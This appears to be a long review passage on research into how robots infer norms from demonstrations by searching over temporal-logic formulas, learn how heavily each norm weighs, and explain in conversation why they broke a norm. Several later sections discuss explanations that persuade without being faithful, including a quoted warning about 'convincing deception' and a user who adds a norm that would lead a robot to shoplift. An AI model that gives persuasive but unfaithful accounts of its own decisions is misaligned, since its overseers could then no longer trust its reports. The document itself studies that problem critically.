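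This is a good answer, but it makes the gap between the two methods look wider than it is. A designer can guess that payments, promises and requests will matter without knowing any particular norm about them. Norm inference needs similar foresight, because someone has to give the machine propositions such as "due" and "paid" before it can build a formula from them. Kasenberg and colleagues concede this, and add that IRL usually depends on chosen features too. Norm inference's remaining advantage is that designers don't have to decide in advance how the machine should combine these facts or how long it should remember them.

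### Searching for a formula

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) treated norm inference as a search problem. An apprentice watches a demonstrator act in a Markov decision process that the apprentice fully understands. It then looks for short LTL formulas that fit the demonstrations much better than they fit random behaviour. This comparison rules out formulas that fit any behaviour, such as "the room is always either clean or not clean", from which the apprentice would learn nothing.

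They measure how well a formula φ fits with the violation cost from their planning work, this time without weights:

Score(φ) = Viol(demonstrated behaviour) − Viol(random behaviour)

Lower scores are better. The formula about the room scores zero, since nobody can violate it.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried two ways of calculating the first term. The outcome-based measure uses only the states that the demonstrator passed through, and assumes random behaviour after the demonstration ends. The action-based measure uses the demonstrator's choices in each state to calculate the expected violation cost, assuming random choices in states that the demonstrator never visited. It therefore counts good choices in the demonstrator's favour even when the outcome is bad. If a doctor does everything right and the patient still dies, an apprentice who saw only the outcome would learn the wrong lesson.

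They searched for formulas using genetic programming, which starts with a random population, keeps the better formulas, and produces new ones by swapping parts and making small changes. Each run had a population of 100 formulas and lasted 50 generations, and every formula had to begin with "always". At the end, the program kept the formulas that no other formula beat on both length and fit. There may be several of these, and a person then has to decide how much extra length to accept for a better fit.

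### Two small worlds

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on two simulated problems, with 20 runs for each measure.

| | SlimChance | CleaningWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 states, 2 actions | 77 states, 5 actions |
| Formula behind the demonstrations | G good | G((X vacuum) U roomClean) |
| Runs that kept it, outcome-based | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Runs that kept it, action-based | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
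| Average time, outcome-based | 175 seconds | 5 hours 19 minutes |
| Average time, action-based | 372 seconds | 9 hours 9 minutes |

In SlimChance, the agent can try to reach a good state, which works 1% of the time, or not try, which never works. The demonstrator wanted the good state to always hold, so it tried at every step, but in two of its three demonstrations it never succeeded. In 18 of the 20 outcome-based runs, the search kept, instead of the right formula, "always false", which nothing can satisfy. The two formulas are equally short and had practically the same score. When the search took the demonstrator's choices into account, it kept the right formula every time.

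CleaningWorld consists of a dirty room and a vacuum robot with a small battery. The demonstrator's formula means roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". Nothing in this world happens by chance, so the three demonstrations were identical, and the apprentice in effect had a single example of ten steps. In that example, the robot vacuumed twice, recharged, vacuumed twice more and recharged again, with one unit of dirt still on the floor.

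The room was therefore never clean while the apprentice was watching, but all 20 runs under both measures kept "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean". This makes sense given the scoring. With one unit of dirt left and a charged battery, even random behaviour has a reasonable chance of finishing the cleaning, whereas a robot that acted randomly from the start would probably run out of battery first.

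The search found the demonstrator's own formula but discarded it. That formula has five symbols and scored −75.11 on the action-based measure, while "always eventually clean" has three and scored −75.16. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that "the room is always clean" is arguably the better description because it is simpler and produces the same behaviour.

That is fair for this room, but if the robot also had a mop, the original formula would require it to vacuum, while the simpler ones would leave it free to mop. This hardly matters for a cleaning robot. But many norms, such as asking before borrowing something, are about how people do things as well as the result, and a search that is biased towards short formulas will tend to drop the "how" unless the demonstrations show why it is needed. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that future work could address this by having the apprentice make up new situations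 and ask the demonstrator what to do in them.

They acknowledge other limits. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length, so the search is good at finding short, roughly correct formulas but poor at finding long, accurate ones. On CleaningWorld, the action-based search took six or seven seconds per formula, and they say the method would certainly be intractable for much larger problems. They also concede that simple reward functions could describe both examples, and that IRL would likely find them more quickly. The results support only the claim that norm inference can work, which is what they meant the experiments to show.

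### A robot that needs consent

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* attempted a more direct comparison with IRL. Kasenberg and colleagues imagined a robot that looks after a sick person and should give care only while the person wants it. At each step, the person has a 0.1 probability of signalling consent and a 0.1 probability of withdrawing it, and the robot has to remember the latest signal. The state records whether the person has just given consent, whether they have just withdrawn it, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, but not what the person currently wants.

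A planner given the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program then inferred a reward function from them and acted on it. Across 500 trials, the resulting robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps, either by giving care without consent or by withholding care the person wanted.

The test that produced these very poor results for IRL has a flaw. The state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so the robot could obey any new signal and otherwise repeat its last action. After the person's first signal, this policy follows the norm perfectly and requires no memory beyond the present state. A reward function that took the robot's actions into account could teach the robot this policy.

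IRL probably failed because of how the experiment set up the rewards. Kasenberg and colleagues gave the program one feature for each of the six states, so the rewards seem to have depended on states alone. The robot's choice affects only the record of whether it gave care, and the person's signals arrive at random whatever the robot does. With such rewards, if giving care is better in one state, it is better in all of them. The robot would then either always give care or never give it, and would be wrong about half the time on average, which fits the results. The three-room example doesn't have this flaw, so the theoretical argument against standard IRL still stands, but the experiment adds little to it.

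They also didn't report running norm inference on the same task. They say it could find the norm in principle but would take a long time because the formula is complex. By the 2017 paper's way of counting, the consent formula has 15 symbols, while the longest formulas in that paper's results have five. So the comparison doesn't show that norm inference would succeed where the other method failed.

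### Seeing norms where there are none

Kasenberg and colleagues also tried the reverse case, in which the demonstrator has no norms and only maximises a reward. They placed it in a grid of 16 cells, gave each cell a random reward, and made one move in five go astray. The apprentice watched 30 demonstrations, inferred formulas about which cells to visit, and followed those formulas. Over 50 trials, it often earned nearly as much as the demonstrator, although it earned clearly less with some of the formulas. It probably did well because the best plan in such a grid is usually to head for a good cell and stay near it, which is easy to express as a norm.

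They compare this result to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. One can predict what an object will do from its physics, from the purpose it was designed for, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett argued that treating an object as an agent can be useful even if it has no beliefs or desires. Similarly, an apprentice might predict a demonstrator well by assuming that it follows a norm, whether or not it does.

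They present the choice between norm inference and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a kind of wager. If the demonstrator follows norms, norm inference can capture them and IRL may not be able to. If the demonstrator only maximises rewards, norm inference still does fairly well. They accept without testing that IRL works in the second case, so the argument depends on how much worse an apprentice does there by looking for norms. The grid results suggest that the difference is often small, at least when the best behaviour is simple.

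The analogy also shows why the method falls short as a way to learn ethics. A formula that predicts what someone does might describe a duty, a habit or a vice. Arnold and colleagues had made a similar point about IRL, arguing that a machine that inferred rewards by watching shoppers who steal when they gain more by it would learn to steal. In their example, a shopper can buy a trinket for $30 that is worth $60 to them, or steal it and risk a penalty of 100. Buying it yields 30, and stealing it yields 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so the shopper gains more by stealing whenever that chance is below 30%.

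An apprentice looking for norms would do no better, since "always leave with the trinket" would fit the thieves' behaviour well. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that bad examples are a problem for any method that learns morality by observation. They claim only that a machine with explicit norms is easier to retrain by other means, such as talking to it.

That helps if someone notices the error, but it doesn't help the machine notice it. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson defines morality as a set of objective norms that may not exist in the minds or behaviour of a given population. If there are norms like that, a machine can't find them by watching people.

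### Learning how much each norm matters

A machine with the right norms would still need to know which of them should give way when they conflict. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, presented at the same 2018 conference, Kasenberg and Scheutz reverse their planning problem by assuming that the norms are known and inferring their weights from behaviour.

In his summary of the research, Kasenberg explains that the algorithm estimates from the demonstrations how often the demonstrator takes each action in each situation, where a situation includes the status of every norm. It compares these frequencies with what the planner would do under some set of weights. It measures the difference using relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The algorithm then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the difference. The summary mentions tests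 of the planner and of norm inference but gives no experimental results for this algorithm.

The vacuum robot example shows the limits of learning this way. An apprentice that saw the robot interrupt the phone call instead of vacuuming up the glass could infer, with the other weights fixed, only that the robot's safety has a weight above about 104. A weight of 150 or 2,000 would lead to the same choice as the actual 200. Multiplying every weight by ten would not change the robot's behaviour either. To narrow the range, an apprentice would have to see the robot face many different conflicts, and serious conflicts are rare in ordinary life. Two sets of weights that fit all the past behaviour might still lead to opposite actions in a new dilemma.

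Kasenberg planned to combine the two methods so that a machine could learn a set of norms and their weights together. This would match the real problem more closely, because people's behaviour is often a compromise between norms and no single formula would describe it well. It would also make an already slow search much larger.

### Later work on learning rules from behaviour

Kasenberg and colleagues were already looking for faster methods in 2018. They cited a more efficient search method by Vazquez-Chanlatte and others, but it covered only rules whose truth can be determined within a fixed number of steps. Such rules could include "pay by the end of the month" but not "never lie", since a lie might always come later. Other researchers have shortened the search by considering only formulas built from a few common templates. This saves time but assumes that the true norm fits one of the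 templates.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson, in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, relaxed two of the method's other assumptions. Their algorithm learns the propositions as well as the formula, so a designer doesn't have to supply the whole vocabulary. It also allows for demonstrators who complete the task suboptimally and whose preferences aren't fully known, by looking for rules under which the demonstrations would make sense as attempts to minimise a cost function. This substantially reduces the weakness that Kasenberg and colleagues conceded, though the demonstrations must still be successful. Learned propositions might also be harder to read than ones a person has named, which would take away some of the appeal of using logic.

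*Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also improved IRL, by accounting for the different norms that apply in different contexts. A household robot, for example, should take account of privacy when it enters a bathroom where someone may be present. Because of this work, explicit norms and learned rewards now look less like competing approaches than they did in 2017. Kasenberg and colleagues had suggested that the two might work together on some problems.

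More recently, Skaisgiris (2025), in *Inductive Learning of Temporal Advice Formulae for Guiding Planners*, used learned temporal formulas as advice on where to look for a good plan, which reinforcement learning usually needs a great deal of trial and error to find. This is an easier job than learning norms, because a planner that gets bad advice may only lose time, whereas a care robot that learns the wrong rule about consent could harm its patient.

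## Can a machine explain why it broke a norm?

A care robot that has learned the wrong rule about consent is easier to correct if people can ask it which rules it follows and why it acted as it did. Kasenberg worked on how machines can answer such questions from 2019 to 2021. Because his planner stores each norm as a separate formula, a program can look up which norms the agent broke and work out what following them would have involved. It is harder to show that the answer accurately describes how the agent made its decision and isn't just persuasive.

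### A robot goes shopping

In *Generating justifications for norm-related agent decisions*, which the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded, Kasenberg and colleagues use a test scenario called ShopWorld. A user sends a robot to a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The user wants both, but the robot has only enough money for one. It can pick up an item, put it down, buy it or leave, and nothing physically stops it from leaving without paying. It has two rules:

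⟨o⟩.G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

⟨o⟩.F(leave ∧ holding(o))

The first rule forbids shoplifting, and the second requires the robot to leave with as many items as possible. Both are written in violation enumeration language (VEL), an extension of LTL that can refer to objects. The ⟨o⟩ means the robot counts violations item by item, so stealing two things is worse than stealing one.

Each rule has a priority as well as a weight. The robot can trade off rules of equal priority by weight, but it cannot break a higher-priority rule to avoid breaking lower-priority ones, however many there are. The ban on shoplifting ranks higher, so the robot picks up the glasses, buys them and leaves without the watch.

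If the user asks which rules it broke, the robot answers that it did not leave the store while holding the watch. The user can then ask why it didn't leave with everything, and the robot replies that it could have, "but that would have broken more important rules". If the user asks how it would have done that, the robot lists the steps: pick up the glasses, pick up the watch, buy the watch and leave. The user asks which rule this would have broken, and the robot says that it would have left with glasses it had not bought. When the user asks how that would have been worse, the robot answers that taking the glasses without paying is worse than leaving without the watch.

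### How the program finds an answer

Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020) give the algorithm behind these replies in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*. The algorithm handles questions of the form "Why ψ?", where ψ is a formula about the robot's behaviour.

The program first checks whether ψ is true of what the robot did. If the user asks why the robot didn't buy anything, ψ is false, and the robot replies that it bought the glasses. If ψ is true, the program looks for any plan that would make it false. If there is none, as with "Why didn't you buy everything?", the robot answers that it was impossible. Otherwise, the program plans again under the robot's own rules, with "make ψ false" added as the top priority. It then compares the resulting plan, which is the least bad way of doing what the user asked about, with what the robot did.

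The program constructs a plan to steal the glasses only when somebody asks about it, so the robot didn't consider and reject that plan while it was in the shop. The explanation doesn't retrace the robot's computation, but it is true of the standard by which the robot decided, because the planner chooses only by the rules and their ranking and always finds a best plan. Any plan for leaving with everything must therefore have ranked no higher than the one the robot followed, and the program shows where the best of those plans falls short.

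Some answers leave out the cause the user wanted to know about. If the user asks why the robot bought the glasses, it says that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking more important rules. That is correct, but the robot doesn't say that it bought the glasses because its planner picked arbitrarily between two equally good plans. It also doesn't say that it lacked the money to buy everything. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't try to find out why something was impossible.

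An answer can also be correct for a question the user didn't ask. The 2020 paper gives the formula for "Why didn't you leave the store while holding everything?" as ∀x.G¬(leftStore ∧ holding(x)), which means the robot left with nothing. The robot did leave with the glasses, so the program should reject that premise. The formula needs ∃x ("for some item") instead of ∀x ("for every item"), as printed in a 2021 article. This was probably a slip in the text, but a parser that made the same mistake would mislead a user who never sees the formula.

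For users who want proof, the program finds the smallest set of facts that establishes a violation. In a version of ShopWorld with one item and no money, three facts about the last step prove the theft: the robot has left, it is holding the item, and it has not bought it. The dialogue system doesn't yet pass these facts on. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) develops a similar idea about which observations are enough to determine the verdict on a run of events, and which would have to change to reverse it.

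The method works only in a world where every action has one certain result. It can't explain the choices of the vacuum robot, whose human housemate moves at random, because leaving the broken glass might or might not have led to an injury, so there is no single alternative to describe. Kasenberg and colleagues say it is also unclear how a robot should explain a bad outcome caused by bad luck. They assume that the robot knows exactly how its environment works. A robot with a mistaken model could report that something was impossible when it wasn't.

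The 2018 planner penalized the agent for each step at which it suspended a norm, whereas the new one records only whether the robot has broken a rule for a given item. This is enough for a shopping trip, but a robot that had to keep a floor clean at all times would again gain nothing by cleaning after the first mess. The new planner also still scales poorly, and Kasenberg and colleagues call it "impractical for nontrivial domains" on their conference poster.

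### From a formula to a sentence

The robot has to express its rules in English, which Kasenberg and colleagues treat as the main problem of the 2019 paper. The ban on shoplifting goes through these steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the counted variable as "every" | ∀o.G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)) |
| Move "not" to the front | ¬∃o.F(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)) |
| Build a clause around one main verb | not: "I eventually leave the store while holding *o* which I have not bought" |
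| Replace the variable with words, drop "eventually", restore "not" and add "must" | "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought" |

To choose the main verb, the program puts positive conditions before negative ones and actions before states. "Leave" therefore becomes the main verb, and the other conditions follow in clauses beginning with "while" or "which". The program then inserts the finished clause into a template, such as "I could have … but that would have broken more important rules".

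The English is slightly less accurate than the formula. The robot says it must leave the store while holding everything, but its rule is to take as many things as it can. Kasenberg and colleagues considered wording that kept the distinction but decided it would make the sentences needlessly complex. The robot also lists its rules without giving their ranking, which a user learns only by asking why.

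The program can translate only a small part of VEL. A rule must consist of one "always" or "eventually" applied to a list of conditions joined by "and", so the program cannot translate the rent norm, which uses "until". Kasenberg and colleagues doubt that every VEL formula has a coherent English equivalent.

### What readers made of the explanations

To test the explanations, Kasenberg and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They lost one person's data to a technical failure. The remaining 89 participants were 54 men, 32 women, two people who chose "other" and one who gave no answer, with a mean age of 35.4. Each participant read five transcripts of conversations with the robot.

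The study compared the robot's replies from the full system with two baselines. The "content" baseline used brief handwritten replies, such as "The alternative was impossible", that gave no details of the alternative or the rules. The "surface" baseline had the same content as the full system but stated the formulas almost literally, with phrases like "always not leave the store and holding thing".

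Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate (intelligibility), that they understood how it makes decisions (mental model), and that they trusted its "ability to obey norms in a principled way" (trust).

| Measure | Overall effect of version | Share of variance explained | Full system against surface baseline | Full system against content baseline |
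|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | F(2,86) = 14.26, p < .001 | 25% | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| Mental model | F(2,86) = 16.82, p < .001 | 28% | p < .001 | p = .001 |
| Trust | F(2,86) = 5.70, p = .005 | 12% | p = .004 | p = .060 |

The full system did significantly better than both baselines on every measure, except that participants didn't trust it significantly more than the brief replies. The two baselines didn't differ significantly from each other on any measure. Kasenberg and colleagues had predicted that participants would trust the full system more than either baseline, and they overstated the result in 2019 when they wrote that the study confirmed their hypotheses. They corrected this in their 2020 paper, where they claimed an advantage in trust over only one baseline. They also wrote that the study shouldn't count as support for the explanation algorithm itself, since the versions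 differed mainly in their language.

The study measured persuasion. Participants saw only the transcripts, so a robot that produced the same sentences by a different process would have received the same ratings. People can also feel they understand how a robot makes decisions and be wrong.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more demanding test, designed for language models, in which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In ShopWorld, the experimenters could have asked participants what the robot would do with enough money for both items, then compared the predictions with the planner's output. This would have taken little effort and could have shown whether people learned anything true about the robot from the explanations.

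### Changing the rules in conversation

In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, Kasenberg and colleagues let users change the robot's norms as well as ask about them. "You must" or "you must not" adds a norm, while "you don't have to" or "you may" removes one. "Suppose" introduces a hypothetical change, and "make it so" puts that change into effect.

In one example, the user tells the robot after its shopping trip that it must not leave the store. When the user then asks which rules it broke, the robot lists leaving the store along with failing to take the watch. This answer correctly compares its past behaviour with its present rules, but it is misleading as an account of the robot's decision, because the rule against leaving didn't exist when the robot left.

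Changing the robot's rules also undermines its answers to "why" questions. The algorithm assumes that what the robot actually did was at least as good as any alternative. Under the new rule, staying in the shop would have been better, and the papers don't discuss how the robot should then explain why it left. To answer truthfully, it would need a record of the rules it had at the time.

Hypothetical changes are a good way to find out what a rule does. In the example, the user asks the robot to suppose it didn't have to leave with everything. The robot answers that it would have left the store and broken no rules. But buying the glasses first would have broken no rules either, so unless the planner also prefers short plans, the robot is reporting another arbitrary choice.

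Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, proves that a similar problem affects agents trained by reinforcement learning. Weakening a rule, retraining the agent and comparing its behaviour can fail to show whether the rule influenced it. The same behaviour can be optimal under both versions of the rule, so any difference may come only from how training chose between equally good behaviours. Bacchiani also shows that an agent can satisfy a rule without meeting the situation it covers. A robot that never enters a shop obeys the ban on shoplifting, but the ban doesn't explain the robot's behaviour.

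Kasenberg and colleagues assume that a new norm outranks all earlier ones. If so, a new order to leave with everything would outrank the ban on stealing, and the robot would shoplift. To guard against malicious users, they suggest that only trusted people should be able to remove norms, and that some moral norms should perhaps be permanent. Removing a norm is awkward even for honest users, who must specify it exactly. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams later addressed part of the problem in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (2022), with robots that check whether a person is authorised to give an instruction and explain any refusal.

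### Accurate and in time

*Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) sets a standard for explanations from robots that work among people. An explanation should correctly describe what caused the action, what purpose it served and which norms constrained it. It should also come quickly enough to be useful and suit what the listener already knows.

They borrow an example from philosophy to distinguish predicting something from explaining its cause. Someone can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. They reason that a person might likewise predict everything a robot does without knowing why, so passing a prediction test wouldn't show that the person understood the causes.

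Norms matter in explanations because people can mistake a robot's behaviour for a malfunction if they don't know the norm behind it. A robot that sits still with a low battery seems broken until it explains that a child is blocking the charger. But the norm it cites must really have guided it. Arnold and colleagues call a robot's claim that it was only trying to help "crass and manipulative" if nothing in its design represents helping. They warn that explainability is compatible with "convincing deception" when nothing ties a system's account of itself to how it chose its action. In reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, they also say that citing norms does not make a robot moral or excuse its designers.

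Research on language models supports the warning. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten older open-weight models by having them classify a text, then edit it as little as possible to change their own classification. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the models first had to identify the key evidence, their edits looked better as explanations because they more closely matched human judgements of what mattered. However, the edits were less faithful, because they changed the classification less often.

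The Tufts system is much safer in this respect, because the formulas in its explanations are the ones its planner uses. Arnold and colleagues describe its answers as "accurate, but imprecise", since each is short and the user can ask for more. They also say that the comparison with an alternative plan "well approximates" the robot's reasoning, although they conclude that explanations should not approximate. That standard seems too strict here, because a true statement of why one plan ranks above another is worth having even if it leaves out most of the calculation.

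The system meets the standard best on norms and fairly well on purposes, which it also expresses as formulas. It does less well on causes because it can't explain physical accidents, such as dropping the watch, or what made something impossible. Speed is also a problem because each new "why" question may require more planning, although the system stores its explanation so that it can answer follow-up questions quickly.

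The Tufts system is weakest at suiting its explanations to the listener. Arnold and colleagues describe a patrol robot near Los Angeles that reminded people not to litter. During a fight, a bystander pressed its buttons to call the police, but the buttons did not do that, and the robot continued on its route. The bystander needed the robot to say, without being asked, that it could not call the police. The Tufts system waits for questions, expects them in set phrases and keeps no record of what people believe about it.
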